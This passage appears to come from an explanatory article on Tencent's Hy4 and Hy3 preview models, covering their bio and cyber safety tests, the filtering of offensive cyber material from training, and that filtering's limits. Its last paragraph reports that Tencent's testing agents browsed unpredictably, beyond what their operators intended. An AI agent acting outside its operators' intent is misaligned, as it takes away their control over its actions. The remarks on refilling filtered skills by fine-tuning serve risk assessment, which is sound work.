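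Tencent's security specialists then tested Hy4 and found no sign that it was more likely to help people break into software or that it could make harmful biological experiments substantially easier, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reported that Tencent put the model's biological capabilities well below high-risk thresholds. Around the same time, Yao Shunyu warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics.

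If Tencent is right about Hy4's biological capabilities, Hy3 preview was probably below the thresholds too, because it is a weaker model. The same argument doesn't work for hacking, because Tencent kept offensive cybersecurity material out of Hy4's training but has not reported doing so for Hy3 preview. The older model could therefore contain more information about attacks, despite being worse at programming in general.

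Filtering also has limits. Tencent trained Hy4 to find flaws in software and help repair them, and an attacker can use it to find flaws without repairing them. A user can also put a hacking manual in the prompt, and Tencent's models should be fairly good at using one because the company has worked hard on context learning. The filter also makes the model less useful to defenders, many of whom do penetration testing for a living.

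Tencent released a safety evaluation card with Hy4's weights on 20 November, TechNode reported. The card fulfilled at least part of Tencent's promise to publish system cards and went beyond the documentation for Hy3 preview. Tencent released Hy4 under Apache 2.0 with resources for fine-tuning, so tests of the original model cover only part of the risk. The most useful tests would measure what Hy4 can do after someone has tried to train the missing skills back into it.

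Filtering does not prevent agents from acting in ways their operators did not intend. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unpredictably while browsing and looked up information on Amap, Alibaba's map service. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reported that Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved. Tencent promised tighter control of its agents' internet access and closer monitoring. Anyone who runs Hy3 preview or Hy4 as an agent on their own server has to provide those controls.
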